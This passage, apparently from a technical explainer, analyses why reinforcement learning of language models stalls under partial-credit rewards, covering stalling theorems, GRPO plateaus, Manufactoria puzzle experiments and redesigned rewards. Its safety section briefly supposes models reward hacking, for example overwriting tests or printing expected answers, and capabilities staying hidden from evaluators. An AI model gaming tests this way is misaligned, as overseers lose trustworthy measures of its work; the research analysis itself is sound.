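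The proof divides the first run into two phases. In the first, the mediocre output's logit grows much faster than the best output's, and the best output's probability keeps falling until all outputs other than the mediocre one have a combined probability of order $p^{14/13}$. In the second, the gradient is close to zero, because softmax gradients vanish as a policy concentrates on one output. The policy then needs time inversely proportional to that combined probability to escape.

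The delay can be "arbitrarily long" only across different starting policies. For any given one, the theorem gives a finite minimum delay, which grows without limit only as the best output becomes rarer. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly because the exponents are close together. Ignoring constants, it doubles only when the best output becomes about 8,000 times rarer ($2^{13}$). The real delay can be much longer than this lower bound, as it is for the three outputs above.

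Three simplifications separate this setting from a language model:

- The outputs have orthonormal features. In the general model, a vector of features describes each output, and the logit is the inner product of that vector with the policy's parameters. Orthonormal means that the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so learning about one output does not directly change another's logit.
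- Training uses exact gradients. It averages over every possible output, including those too rare to turn up in any sample.
- There is only one prompt, so nothing carries over between tasks.

The full statement also severely restricts the starting policy. With rewards of −1, 0.8 and 1, the bad outputs must have a combined probability between 4% and 8%, and the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million. So the policy already gives the mediocre answer at least nine times in ten. The three-output example, with 79% on the bad answer, follows the same rule for logits but is far from meeting these conditions.

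Simulations suggest that the conditions are stricter than necessary. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible outputs and the same three reward levels. The mediocre output had an initial probability of 50%, and the best had 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy stalled at the mediocre output, for longer when the best output was initially rarer. When the mediocre reward was lowered to −1, the policy moved directly to the best output. Using sampled gradients instead of exact ones gave similar results.

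The assumption of exact gradients makes the theorem more surprising, if anything, because training stalls even though the best answer contributes to every update. Failure to sample that answer therefore can't explain the stall. Sampling adds a further difficulty, because at a probability of 0.05%, the best output would appear in about one in 250 groups of eight samples.

### Does the stall end?

According to Mei and Osband, softmax training with exact gradients is certain to converge to the best policy, but it may take exponentially long to leave a bad region. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* had already shown that such training can reach the global optimum under some regularity conditions.

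How long the stall lasts depends on the update as well as the reward. Mei and Osband study a modified update that weights each output's contribution by a function of its advantage times its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability). This nearly removes the influence of rare, bad answers, which sustains the mediocre one. In the limiting version, which ignores every output with a negative advantage, the time to escape the plateau grows at most logarithmically with the initial odds against the best output. Most of the plateau disappears even though the reward and the starting policy are unchanged. They also give an example where the method gets stuck when different situations share parameters, as they do in a neural network. In a test with a small network classifying handwritten digits, the method still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary update.

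Similarity between outputs matters even more, and it can make the stall either vanish or last forever. Without orthonormal features, each output's logit responds to every other output:

$$\frac{d\ell(y)}{dt} = \sum_z \pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle,$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the feature vector of $y$ and the angle brackets denote the inner product. Take the three outputs again, with vectors of length 1, and let the mediocre and best outputs have an inner product of $c$ while the bad one stays at right angles to both. The best output's logit now starts to change at $0.0162 + 0.284c$. At $c = 0.5$ this is 0.158, almost ten times the original rate. At $c = -0.5$ it is −0.126, so reinforcing the mediocre answer actively pushes down the best one's logit.

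When the inner product is negative, Shang and colleagues prove a longer minimum delay. They also prove that, for some starting policies, the average reward never rises above the mediocre reward, even though some setting of the same parameters would produce the best output almost every time.

With a positive inner product, the mediocre output helps the best one only temporarily. Once the average reward passes the mediocre reward, the mediocre output's advantage turns negative, which lowers the best output's logit. The best output's own growth has to overcome this effect. For one range of feature vectors, a proof shows that it does, and that partial credit then causes no delay beyond the order of $1/p$. If the two outputs are similar enough, refusing partial credit prevents the policy from ever getting near the best reward.

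For a program, this suggests that reinforcing the six-test version should also make the full solution more likely if the full solution adds a few cases to the same code. If the full solution needs a different algorithm, reinforcing the partial program may lead away from it. This is an analogy, since no one has measured the corresponding similarities for the ten-test example, and in a neural network they would change during training.

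### A test with pairs of instructions

Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models. They added the same two formatting instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts, then used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B under each of two rewards. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the answer followed, and the other gave credit only if the answer followed both.

The first pair combined an easy instruction, to start the answer with a verb, and a hard one, to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. With partial credit, the model learned to start with a verb but never learned the alphabet rule. With the all-or-nothing reward, it could learn both. The second pair required exactly 13 numbers and every word on a new line. The untrained model followed these two instructions about equally often, and both rewards tended to work. The same contrast appeared in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct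 and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct with other instructions.

However, all-or-nothing reward succeeded in only about half of the runs on the verb and alphabet pair. In the rest, the model learned neither instruction because it sampled too few fully correct answers. Results varied even with a fixed random seed, because small differences in how the processors computed could change the outcome. The choice on this pair was therefore between reliably learning half the task and having a roughly even chance of learning all of it or none.

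All-or-nothing reward would probably also fail more often for a developer who can sample fewer answers per prompt. Qwen3-1.7B produced 96 answers per prompt, so a success rate of 1% would put at least one full success in about 62% of groups, compared with 8% for groups of eight.

The paper's appendix adds two counterexamples. In each, Qwen3-1.7B initially followed one instruction far more often than the other, yet it quickly learned both with partial credit. One pair of instructions required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other required the model to start its answer with a verb and to count from 10 to 50 while printing only multiples of 7. The all-or-nothing reward also worked on one of these pairs but failed on the other. Shang and colleagues note that such failures often occur when the model almost never follows both instructions at the start of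 training.

Training stalled on one pair of instructions but not on another, even though "Start with a verb" was the easy instruction in both, so a gap in starting probabilities can't be the whole explanation. Similarity might explain the difference, but the experiment did not measure it. The experiment's reward also differs from the theorem's, because following only the hard instruction earns 0.5, the same as following only the easy one.

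The experiment shows that the stall happens in language models, but not how common it is, because the researchers tried several pairs per model and reported those they considered representative. They also stopped after 1,000 steps, when success rates had levelled off, so a slow escape of the kind the theory predicts could have come later.

### When every attempt earns the same partial score

Training can also stall while the policy still produces varied outputs. A policy might write a thousand different programs that all pass the same six tests. They all earn the same reward, so GRPO gets no signal.

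*Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima* (Minelli, Turrisi et al., 2026) describes how learning stalls in a simulated robot arm. The arm has to reach a peg, grasp it, lift it, line it up with a hole and insert it, and it earns reward for each stage. Trained with PPO, the arm learned the early stages and then stalled, most often just before insertion. The insertion reward, averaged over five runs, stayed at zero throughout.

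They identify two effects that reinforce each other. Once every attempt ends in the same partial solution, the second model that PPO trains learns to predict that result, and the advantages shrink to near-zero noise. Meanwhile, training reduces the randomness of the arm's movements, because random variation mostly spoils the stages the arm has mastered. With less exploration, the arm finds fewer new rewards, so no signal opposes a further loss of exploration.

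More randomness alone did not reliably solve the problem. Ordinary PPO with a minimum level of random movement either stayed stuck or left the plateau long after the researchers' own method had converged. That method used the same minimum but also compared each movement with 32 alternatives from the same position. This comparison could distinguish better movements from worse ones even when whole attempts scored the same. The method left the plateau after about 650 iterations and reached about 95% of the maximum reward. It also failed when the minimum level of randomness was removed. The experiment used one simulated task and small networks, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not prove that language models behave the same way.

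The noise may not stay near zero under GRPO, because the algorithm enlarges small differences in reward. Suppose an unreliable test fails at random, so that one of eight equally good programs scores 0.5 and the rest score 0.6. That program gets as large a negative advantage as it would if it were the only one in the group that had really failed. On a plateau, GRPO can therefore get no signal from most groups and a strong but meaningless signal from others.

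All-or-nothing reward has the same weakness, so not every plateau should be blamed on partial credit. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems with this kind of reward and found that 28–45% of training batches had no usable signal. Across 245 training configurations, how often this happened early in training explained about 62% of the variation in final accuracy. Part of this relationship may reflect difficulty, which varied between configurations and could affect both. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that 70% of steps in its hardest run had a gradient of exactly zero, and recommends partial credit as a remedy because it gives the policy a gradient to follow.

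That advice is sound as long as earning more partial credit leads toward the full solution and attempts keep getting different rewards, but neither is guaranteed. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) measured how often those differences disappeared in an eight-billion-parameter model trained with rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. All attempts got the same reward in 27–32% of groups of attempts through step 800, and in 44% at step 1,000.

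A remedy for one kind of plateau can make another worse. He et al. add imaginary rewards to a group whose real rewards are all equal, so that the advantages are no longer zero. This raised accuracy by 4–6 percentage points when the reward was all-or-nothing. But when the shared reward is above zero, their formula places the imaginary rewards below it. If applied unchanged to eight programs that all score 0.6, the formula would give each a positive advantage and make the cautious answer even more likely.

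The guide also proposes a test to distinguish stalled runs from finished ones. If most groups have zero variance, learning has collapsed, and if groups still vary at a ceiling, the model has got as far as it can. This test is less informative on a partial-credit plateau. In the ten-test example, a policy that always writes the six-test program has zero variance whether or not the rewrite would earn more, so the test shows that learning has stopped but not whether there was more to learn.

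### What the mechanisms imply for safety

In these equations, an output's logit depends on probabilities, rewards and similarities. No term represents risk or harm, so a stall of this kind does not reflect a preference for safety. It would hold back a rare honest solution and a rare reward hack in the same way.

This gives the restraint reading some support. If the 1% output in the three-output example were a program that overwrites the tests, partial credit would delay its takeover from about 35 units of time to about 10,000. But partial credit would delay an equally rare honest solution just as much, and under the equations the more common of the two grows faster. If a model hacks in 1% of attempts and solves the task honestly in 0.1%, and both earn full reward, the hack's logit initially grows ten times as fast, so the plateau is likely to end with the model hacking.

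The delay is also fragile. In the theorem's setting, the policy eventually moves away from the mediocre output if training continues, and changing the reward or the update can make this happen sooner. The permanent stalls require particular relations between outputs, which a developer could not easily check. A plateau could therefore make a model safer during one training run, but developers could not rely on it in the next.

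The theory supports the hidden-capability reading more strongly, because it describes a policy that stays far below what the same parameters could achieve. It also shows that a plateau can make rare successes even rarer. The best output in the example starts with a probability of 1%, so 128 samples from the base model would have a better than 70% chance of including it. At the bottom of the stall, that chance is below 10%. Someone who sampled only the trained policy would probably conclude that the model could not do the task, although the base model could.

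We can't tell from the theory how often this happens. Softmax never gives any output a probability of zero, so every correct program of finite length is available in principle, whether its probability is one in 100 or one in $10^{30}$. At one in $10^{30}$, no training run would last long enough for the stall to end, so for practical purposes the model lacks the ability. Whether an ability is hidden or missing depends on that starting probability and on how much the partial answer helps to raise it, and both have to be measured in experiments.

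## Experiments that switch from partial credit to all-or-nothing reward

Sun and colleagues ran the clearest test so far of what happens when trainers change the reward during a partial-credit plateau. Their model went from fully solving almost no problems to fully solving nearly all of them, but only after the reward changed and training continued for a long time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that continued training alone ends a plateau.

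### The Manufactoria puzzles

The puzzles belong to DELTA, a set of programming tasks that Sun and colleagues built to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it had never solved before. They adapted the puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols, which a program can change only with a "puller", which removes the colour at the front and routes the robot according to what it found, or a "painter", which adds a colour at the end. The program accepts a robot that reaches the exit and rejects one that goes elsewhere or loops forever. In a blog post, Sun, Cao and colleagues compare this to a Turing machine (the standard theoretical model of a computer) that can read only at the left of its tape and write only at the right.

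Sun and colleagues wanted puzzles that no model could have memorized. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, and the researchers invented both the text syntax and the new puzzles. They also argue that because there are only two kinds of node, the puzzles require strategies unlike those of ordinary programming. This argument is less convincing for HAS, the family of puzzles they studied most. In a HAS puzzle, the model must write a program that accepts a tape if it contains a particular run of colours, such as BRRR (a blue followed by three reds). The textbook method for this is a finite-state machine that tracks how much of the pattern has appeared so far.

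There were 742 HAS puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them in 128 attempts per puzzle.

In one failed answer, the model planned a finite-state machine for BRRR that rejected the robot at the first colour that broke the pattern. This machine gives the right result for every tape that begins with BRRR and every tape that lacks it, and fails only when the pattern comes later. A model that makes this mistake could therefore pass many tests on every puzzle without ever passing all of them. After training, the model wrote a machine that went back to an earlier state after a mismatch and kept searching. The same correction works for any HAS puzzle, so learning it on a few could help with all 742.

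### Three ways to reward the same model

Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 768 programs. The algorithm was GRPO, with no penalty for drifting from the base model.

Training with all-or-nothing reward from the start made no progress because no attempt succeeded. Training with partial credit alone reached the plateau after about 100 steps, with a full-pass rate below 0.01%, or less than one full solution every 13 steps.

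The successful run used partial credit only as a warm-up before switching to all-or-nothing reward. About 450 steps after the switch, the full-pass rate rose sharply from below 1%, and the model eventually solved the whole family. Sun and colleagues call this jump "grokking", a term from earlier research on small networks that memorize their training examples and only much later learn the general rule.

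The model must have been learning during at least part of the flat stretch. An all-or-nothing reward gives no signal without a success, so some attempts must already have been succeeding. At a full-pass rate of 0.1%, a training step would produce 0.77 full solutions on average. At just under 1%, about seven of the 48 groups would contain at least one. An improvement from 0.01% to 0.5% makes successes 50 times as common but is almost invisible on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%.

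Someone who stopped training 400 steps after the switch would have concluded that the new reward had failed too. The flat stretch took a fairly modest amount of compute, roughly 32 hours on 16 H100 processors, since Sun and colleagues needed about three days for 1,000 steps.

The researchers also tried to shorten the wait before the jump. When a puzzle came up again, they added as many as three of the model's recent successful answers to the new group. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also brought the jump forward, but made training less stable. The model sometimes repeated its wrong answer despite the feedback.

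### Why the switch might help

Removing credit for anything short of a full solution probably helps because partial credit keeps reinforcing the better partial answers, even though it gives a full solution the highest score.

Suppose one of 16 programs passes every test, eight score 0.8 and seven score 0.5. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the full solution has an advantage of about +1.9, while the eight programs that scored 0.8 have about +0.7 each, for a total of about +5.7. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the full solution gets +3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26, so the update favours only the full solution.

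The difference is larger in groups with no full solution, and at this stage nearly all groups have none. Partial credit still pushes the policy towards whichever partial programs happened to score best in those groups. All-or-nothing reward produces no update from them, so the policy can keep what it learned in the warm-up until a success appears. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

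### A plateau that did not lead to full solutions

The warm-up failed on a harder family called PREPEND, in which a program must add given colours, such as BR, to the beginning of the tape. The partial score rose modestly, then flattened, and the full-pass rate stayed at zero.

PREPEND is awkward because painters can write only at the end of the tape. One solution is to paint a yellow marker, then blue and red, and then move the original colours one at a time from the front to the back until the marker reaches the front. A program that only paints BR at the end is right for very few tapes, such as the empty one. A program that carries out half of the correct procedure therefore earns little credit, which might be why partial credit did not guide the model to the rest. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to the difficulty of the family and the capacity of the model. They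 rated HAS "easy" and PREPEND "medium", based on how four language models performed in 2025.

Switching the reward would not have helped at that point, since there were no successes to reinforce. PREPEND is therefore a counterexample to the hidden-capability reading. On both families the partial score rose and then levelled off, but on HAS the policy was close enough to a full solution to find one occasionally. The partial-credit curve doesn't distinguish these cases. A developer would have to sample tens of thousands of attempts to tell a full-pass rate of 0.005% from zero.

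### Training on related tasks first

Sun and colleagues also reached HAS by replacing the partial-credit warm-up with a curriculum of easier puzzles. The model trained first on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS.

One of these, REGEX, involves checking whether a tape matches a pattern, such as one or more repetitions of RBR followed by an optional B. The other, COMPR, treats blue as 1 and red as 0 and requires checking whether the resulting binary number is at least a given value, such as 13. The model learned to solve nearly all of HAS after REGEX but stayed at a low pass rate after COMPR. Sun and colleagues explain that REGEX and HAS both involve matching patterns, while COMPR involves interpreting numbers.

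*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports a similar split on a different problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. It had no successes at the start, and ordinary all-or-nothing training produced none. When the training data also included an equal number of graphs with five branches of length five, the model learned to solve the large ones. The algorithm and reward were unchanged.

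Other kinds of easy graphs did not help. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model often explored only two branches of the large graphs before answering. When the easy graphs had five branches of length two, the model learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking on large graphs. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and failed the rest. This plateau came from the choice of tasks, since each answer earned either full credit or none.

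Prakash and Buvanesh also tried two methods that score individual reasoning steps, but both failed on the large graphs. These methods judge a step by whether it raises the chance of eventual success, so they give no signal if every continuation fails. A reward that is meant to be dense can therefore still be useless when the model starts out unable to solve the task. Using stronger models to judge the steps gave some signal, but the trained model's answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Test cases can give a signal even if the model never writes a complete solution, because a program can pass some of them.

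### More training or a different reward?

The hidden-capability reading combines the claim that a plateau ends if training continues on the same reward with the claim that it ends if trainers change the reward. These claims need separate evidence. If the first is true, a policy can leave its plateau without its developers changing anything. If only the second is true, developers can keep the plateau by leaving the reward alone, but anyone else with access to the weights could still end it by training on a different reward.

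The HAS run supports the second claim but doesn't test the first, because the successful run had both a new reward and about 450 extra steps. Sun and colleagues don't describe a control run that keeps partial credit for the same number of additional steps, in the main text or the appendices, so we can't rule out that partial credit would eventually have succeeded too.

The closest experiment to this control used a different task. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on pairs of formatting instructions. The model never learned the alphabet rule in 1,000 steps with partial credit, but sometimes learned it with all-or-nothing reward. This suggests that changing the reward can matter more than training for longer. But they compared separate runs from the base model, so they did not show that switching rewards would have helped a policy already stuck on the plateau.

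There is better evidence that more training can end a plateau when the reward is all-or-nothing from the start. Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, a task on which it occasionally succeeded. Without a warm-up or a switch in reward, the full-pass rate stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around step 200. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that this pattern can arise when training mixes shorter and longer tasks with large gaps in difficulty. Success on tasks of the next length stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly once it becomes noticeable.

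Such rises are far from guaranteed. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), all-or-nothing training unlocked only 22.6% of the tasks that began with no successes. The average success rate on the unlocked tasks rose to about 60%. Longer training can also undo a success. Sun and colleagues' model learned the REGEX family, then collapsed when training continued.

None of this applies directly to partial credit. When only full solutions earn reward, the first one has no other rewarded answers to compete with, whereas on a partial-credit plateau it competes with answers that already earn 0.6 or 0.8. The stalling theorem describes this kind of competition, in which the plateau eventually ends but may last impractically long. For partial-credit plateaus, the claim about changed rewards has been demonstrated strikingly on one family of puzzles, while the claim about longer training still rests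 mostly on theory.

It is also unclear how much the 450 steps depended on luck, since Sun and colleagues list a single random seed, though they saw a long flat stretch and a sudden rise again on HAS with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) measures the role of chance by replaying training from the same saved state, with the same data in the same order, and varying only the randomness of the sampling. It then counts how many problems go from unsolved to solved, or back, with 64 attempts at each problem. Replaying the HAS run this way would show whether the jump comes reliably and how much its timing varies.

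Sun and colleagues did not measure reward hacking, so their result doesn't test the restraint reading's prediction that hacks as well as honest full solutions become more common after a switch to all-or-nothing reward.

### Partial credit without a switch

Partial credit does not always need a second stage of all-or-nothing reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For partial credit, another language model checked for five intermediate results, and the reward grew exponentially with each one. The researchers also prepared two altered versions of the model, one fine-tuned towards the correct answer and one away from it. The table gives the share of 128 attempts that reached the correct answer.

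| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After all-or-nothing reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Fine-tuned away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit alone took the unaltered model most of the way, so rewarding incomplete work does not always cause a plateau. But this result comes from one problem with a reward designed specifically for it, and the model could already solve that problem about once in 25 attempts, whereas HAS started with no successes.

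The model in the bottom row is closer to a plateau. With partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right final answer. It had relearned intermediate steps while its earlier fine-tuning still suppressed the final answer. Clay and colleagues do not report switching it to an all-or-nothing reward, which, as on PREPEND, would have had no successes to reinforce.

Clay and colleagues also trained models to reproduce a film quotation exactly. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5%, and all-or-nothing reward raised this only to 10%. A reward based on how few character edits separated the output from the quotation raised it to nearly 50%. But for a model already fine-tuned on the quotation, the edit-based reward did worse than all-or-nothing. They suggest this was because a near-copy earned almost as much as an exact one. This fits the idea behind the switch, that partial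 credit helps a policy get close to the target but then offers too little extra reward for an exact match. However, they did not try the two rewards in sequence.

### The same schedule on ordinary problems

Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on ordinary coding problems with partial credit for 256 steps, then all-or-nothing reward for the next 512. They found no real benefit over using all-or-nothing reward throughout. Both approaches solved 40.6% of the test problems at the first attempt. With 16 attempts per problem, the model that switched rewards solved 57.8%, compared with 57.6% for the one that didn't.

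The model could already solve many of these problems, and the scores average over all of them, so this is not a failed replication of the HAS result. In separate runs that each used only one kind of reward, 774 of the 3,521 training problems stayed unsolved under both. A switch would have the most to add on those problems, but Li and colleagues report only overall scores for the switched run. Sun and colleagues had warned about such averages, and had also pointed out that training on a large mixed collection returns to any one hard problem too rarely for a few successes to build up.

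Still, the result is a reason not to expect much from a warm-up in general, and Li and colleagues offer an explanation. They took 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 attempts fully succeeded, and used a stronger model to find a correct program for each. One small update using partial credit hardly changed the probability that the model would write the correct program. When they added a reworded correct program to the group of attempts, the same kind of update clearly raised that probability.

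The updates were weak because they conflicted. On 57% of these problems, partial credit reinforced a program with the wrong approach while discouraging one that needed only a small repair. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while a program with a better method failed them all because of a logical error. A warm-up on such problems raises the score without bringing the policy much closer to a full solution.

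A warm-up in mathematics had better results. In the first stage of *ExpRL* (2026), a language model with access to a reference solution graded attempts. This stage raised pass@k on new competition problems before all-or-nothing training began, with larger gains on AIME and HMMT problems than on a set of olympiad problems. The grader's scores for unfinished solutions were noisy, but they broadly tracked the chance that an attempt would end in a correct answer. Test pass rates often did not track this chance on Li and colleagues' coding problems. Whether a later switch can work seems to depend heavily on what the partial credit rewarded.

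## Experiments that redesign partial credit or supply the first steps

The plateau on the HAS puzzles came from one kind of partial credit, the share of tests passed. Two research groups have designed other kinds that kept models improving on tasks where a simpler reward did badly. At least some plateaus therefore seem to come from the specific reward used, not from partial credit in general. Two other studies kept the reward the same and gave the model the beginning of a solution, which can show whether a model is able to finish a solution it would not start.

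### When easy tests outnumber hard ones

Scoring an attempt by the share of tests it passes gives every test equal weight, and most tests are easy. Wang and colleagues measured this with Qwen3-8B on TACO, a collection of programming problems. They called a test easy if more than 80% of the model's attempts passed it. On 53% of the problems, over 90% of the tests were already easy before training, and tests of medium difficulty became easy as training went on. The simplest way for an attempt to beat its group's average is to pass a few more easy tests, so training mostly reinforces passing easy tests. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias because the easy tests dominate the score by their number.

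Their correction gives test $j$ a weight of roughly

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-2\rho_j}}{N(\rho_j)},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the share of the group's attempts that pass the test and $N(\rho_j)$ estimates how many tests have a similar pass rate. The numerator favours hard tests. The denominator stops a large block of similar tests from outweighing a small one. Their worked example has 100 easy tests, which 95% of attempts pass, and ten hard ones, which 20% pass:

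| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed | 90 | 50 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 | 5 |
| Reward: share of all tests | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Reward: weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| Reward: full correction | 0.135 | 0.41 |

Weighting by difficulty alone still favours program A, because there are so many easy tests.

It isn't obvious that program B deserves to win, since it fails half of the easy tests, so the case for the correction is mostly empirical. Wang and colleagues tested it on Codeforces competition problems, allowing up to four tries per problem with test feedback between tries. The model solved 29.4% of the problems when rewarded for the plain share of tests passed, compared with 31.6% under an all-or-nothing reward. It solved 37.6% when rewarded for the reweighted share, and 40.4% when they added a separate reward for passing every test.

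Some of that gain came from other changes to the algorithm, since the model solved 34.7% with those changes and no partial credit. The fairest comparison keeps those changes and the reward for passing everything, and varies only the partial credit. The model solved 35.8% when partial credit was the plain share and 40.4% when it was the reweighted share. The benefit was much smaller when the model had a single try, averaging about 1.3 points over all-or-nothing reward across the benchmarks.

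The correction also reduced the proportion of groups with no training signal from 60–70% to under 25%. But rewarding the plain share of tests passed reduces that proportion too, and it still did worse than giving no partial credit. A more frequent signal helps little if it mostly concerns tests the model can already pass.

Reweighting the tests can end a plateau only if some attempts already pass some of the hard ones. If all the attempts in a group pass the same six tests out of ten, their scores are equal under any weights. The nearly correct program that Li and colleagues described, which failed every test because of one error, would still score zero.

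It might also make some hacks more rewarding. In the worked example, one hard test is worth about 45 easy ones, and a program that just prints the expected answer to a hard test would get the same credit. Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

### Credit for each new step towards the answer

Partial credit can come from a reference solution as well as from a test suite. In progressive point matching, a method from Fu and colleagues, a language model breaks each problem's reference solution into "reasoning points", such as a lemma or an intermediate value. The last point is the final answer. Another language model then judges which points an attempt has reached, and each segment of the attempt earns reward for the new points it adds.

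Naive schemes can favour collecting points over finishing. To avoid this, the method also credits any point that later points have made unnecessary, so an attempt that reaches the goal gets credit for every point, whichever route it took.

This rule leads to a short proof that the method has the same optimal policies as an all-or-nothing reward. Let $n$ be the number of points, including the goal, and let $\phi(s_t)$ be the number credited after step $t$. The reward for the next step is $\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$. Over a whole attempt of $T$ steps, everything cancels except the last term:

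$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big) = \phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0) = \phi(s_T) \le n.$$

An attempt earns $n$ if it reaches the goal and less than $n$ if it doesn't, so the expected total is $n$ only for policies that reach the goal with probability 1. Those are also the only policies with an expected all-or-nothing reward of 1. If at least one such policy exists, the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

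That last condition is strict. If no policy is certain to reach the goal, caution can be optimal again, as in the ten-test example, even if the chance of success is high. With ten points, a policy that reaches the goal 90% of the time and otherwise earns nothing has an expected total of 9, the same as a policy that always collects nine points and never finishes.

A reward can also have the right optimum and still produce a plateau. The share of tests passed already satisfies the same argument, because a program that passes every test gets full credit whatever method it uses. Yet on the HAS puzzles, training with this reward stalled far below the policy that training found after the reward was changed. When its condition holds, the proof rules out a reward that scores incomplete work above complete work, but learning can still stall.

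### How much signal survives on long tasks

Another theorem by Fu and colleagues, on the signal-to-noise ratio of a training update, bears more directly on stalled learning. This ratio is the size of the average update divided by its standard deviation. Suppose a task has $n$ points and the policy reaches each one with probability $p$ once it has the earlier ones. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the ratio shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$ as $n$ grows. If the reward is the share of points reached and applies equally to the whole attempt, the ratio shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, under some conditions on how the points depend on one another.

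The number of attempts needed to average out the noise grows with the inverse square of this ratio. For twenty steps at 70% each, partial credit cuts that number from about 1,250 to 20, ignoring constant factors. Crediting each step separately cuts it further, because the ratio then stays roughly constant when each step depends on the one before and grows as $\sqrt{n}$ when the steps are independent.

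These results assume that $p$ is the same for every step and above zero. If the policy never completed one of the necessary steps, it would never earn credit for anything that depended on that step. Its partial credit would rise to that point and level off, even if each step earned credit separately.

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on two artificial tasks. In one, the model solved a series of unrelated arithmetic puzzles. In the other, it applied a sequence of operations to a matrix, with each operation acting on the previous result. The model learned both tasks faster with progressive point matching than with all-or-nothing reward, and this advantage grew with the length of the task. The advantage grew more slowly on the matrix task, as the theorem predicts.

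They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-Infinite, a generator of word problems whose length the researchers can set. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the right answer after the same amount of training.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| All-or-nothing | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Point matching, credit to the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
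| Point matching, credit to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, one version of point matching did better than all-or-nothing reward and the other did worse. On problems with 16 operations, both versions did several times better than all-or-nothing reward. On the longest problems, only giving credit to each segment made a clear difference.

The runs in the table combined the points with an all-or-nothing reward for the final answer. Without that reward, success on the longest problems fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, barely above the untrained model's rate. Fu and colleagues say this reward teaches the model to format its answer correctly and finish within its token limit. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, cut success to 7.1%. That fits Li and colleagues' suspicion that this division amplifies small differences in partial credit,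 although the GSM-Infinite result doesn't isolate the reason.

### Partial progress on very hard mathematics

The hardest test used 382 mathematics problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on them with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt, within which the untrained model never succeeded. They used only the point-matching reward here. All-or-nothing training gave the model almost nothing to learn from and left its success rate unchanged.

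After training with point matching, the model still succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts at the 4,000-token training limit. With 16,000 tokens, it succeeded in 3.5%, compared with 0.4% for the untrained model. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 14.8% of the problems, compared with 2.3%. Someone who tested it only at the training limit would have missed most of the improvement.

As Fu and colleagues acknowledge, the proof doesn't cover this run, because no policy could be expected to reach the goal reliably in so few tokens. The best a policy can do within that limit is to make as much partial progress as possible. The result fits poorly with the restraint reading, because the reward favoured incomplete work in this setting, yet a policy trained on it produced more complete solutions as soon as it had room to write them.

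Raising the training limit to 8,000 tokens did not clearly help. The policy learned to guess an answer early and stop, which Fu and colleagues attribute to pressure to finish within the limit. Its success rate at 16,000 tokens was 3.9%, about the same as before, and it solved slightly fewer problems when given eight attempts at each.

The rule about full credit at the goal also mattered less than one might expect from the proof. Without it, the policy trained at 4,000 tokens solved 2.1% of attempts instead of 3.5%, but the one trained at 8,000 tokens solved 4.1% instead of 3.9%. The rule was only approximate in practice, because under the prompt for deciding which points make others unnecessary, a final answer should not replace specific derivations.

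Point matching had a modest advantage on a broader set of mathematics problems. It solved its training problems in 25.8% of attempts, compared with 20.3% for all-or-nothing reward. On new competition problems, it scored higher for HMMT 2025 (37.9% against 35.4%) but lower for AIME 2025 (53.5% against 56.0%).

### Training with the opening of a solution

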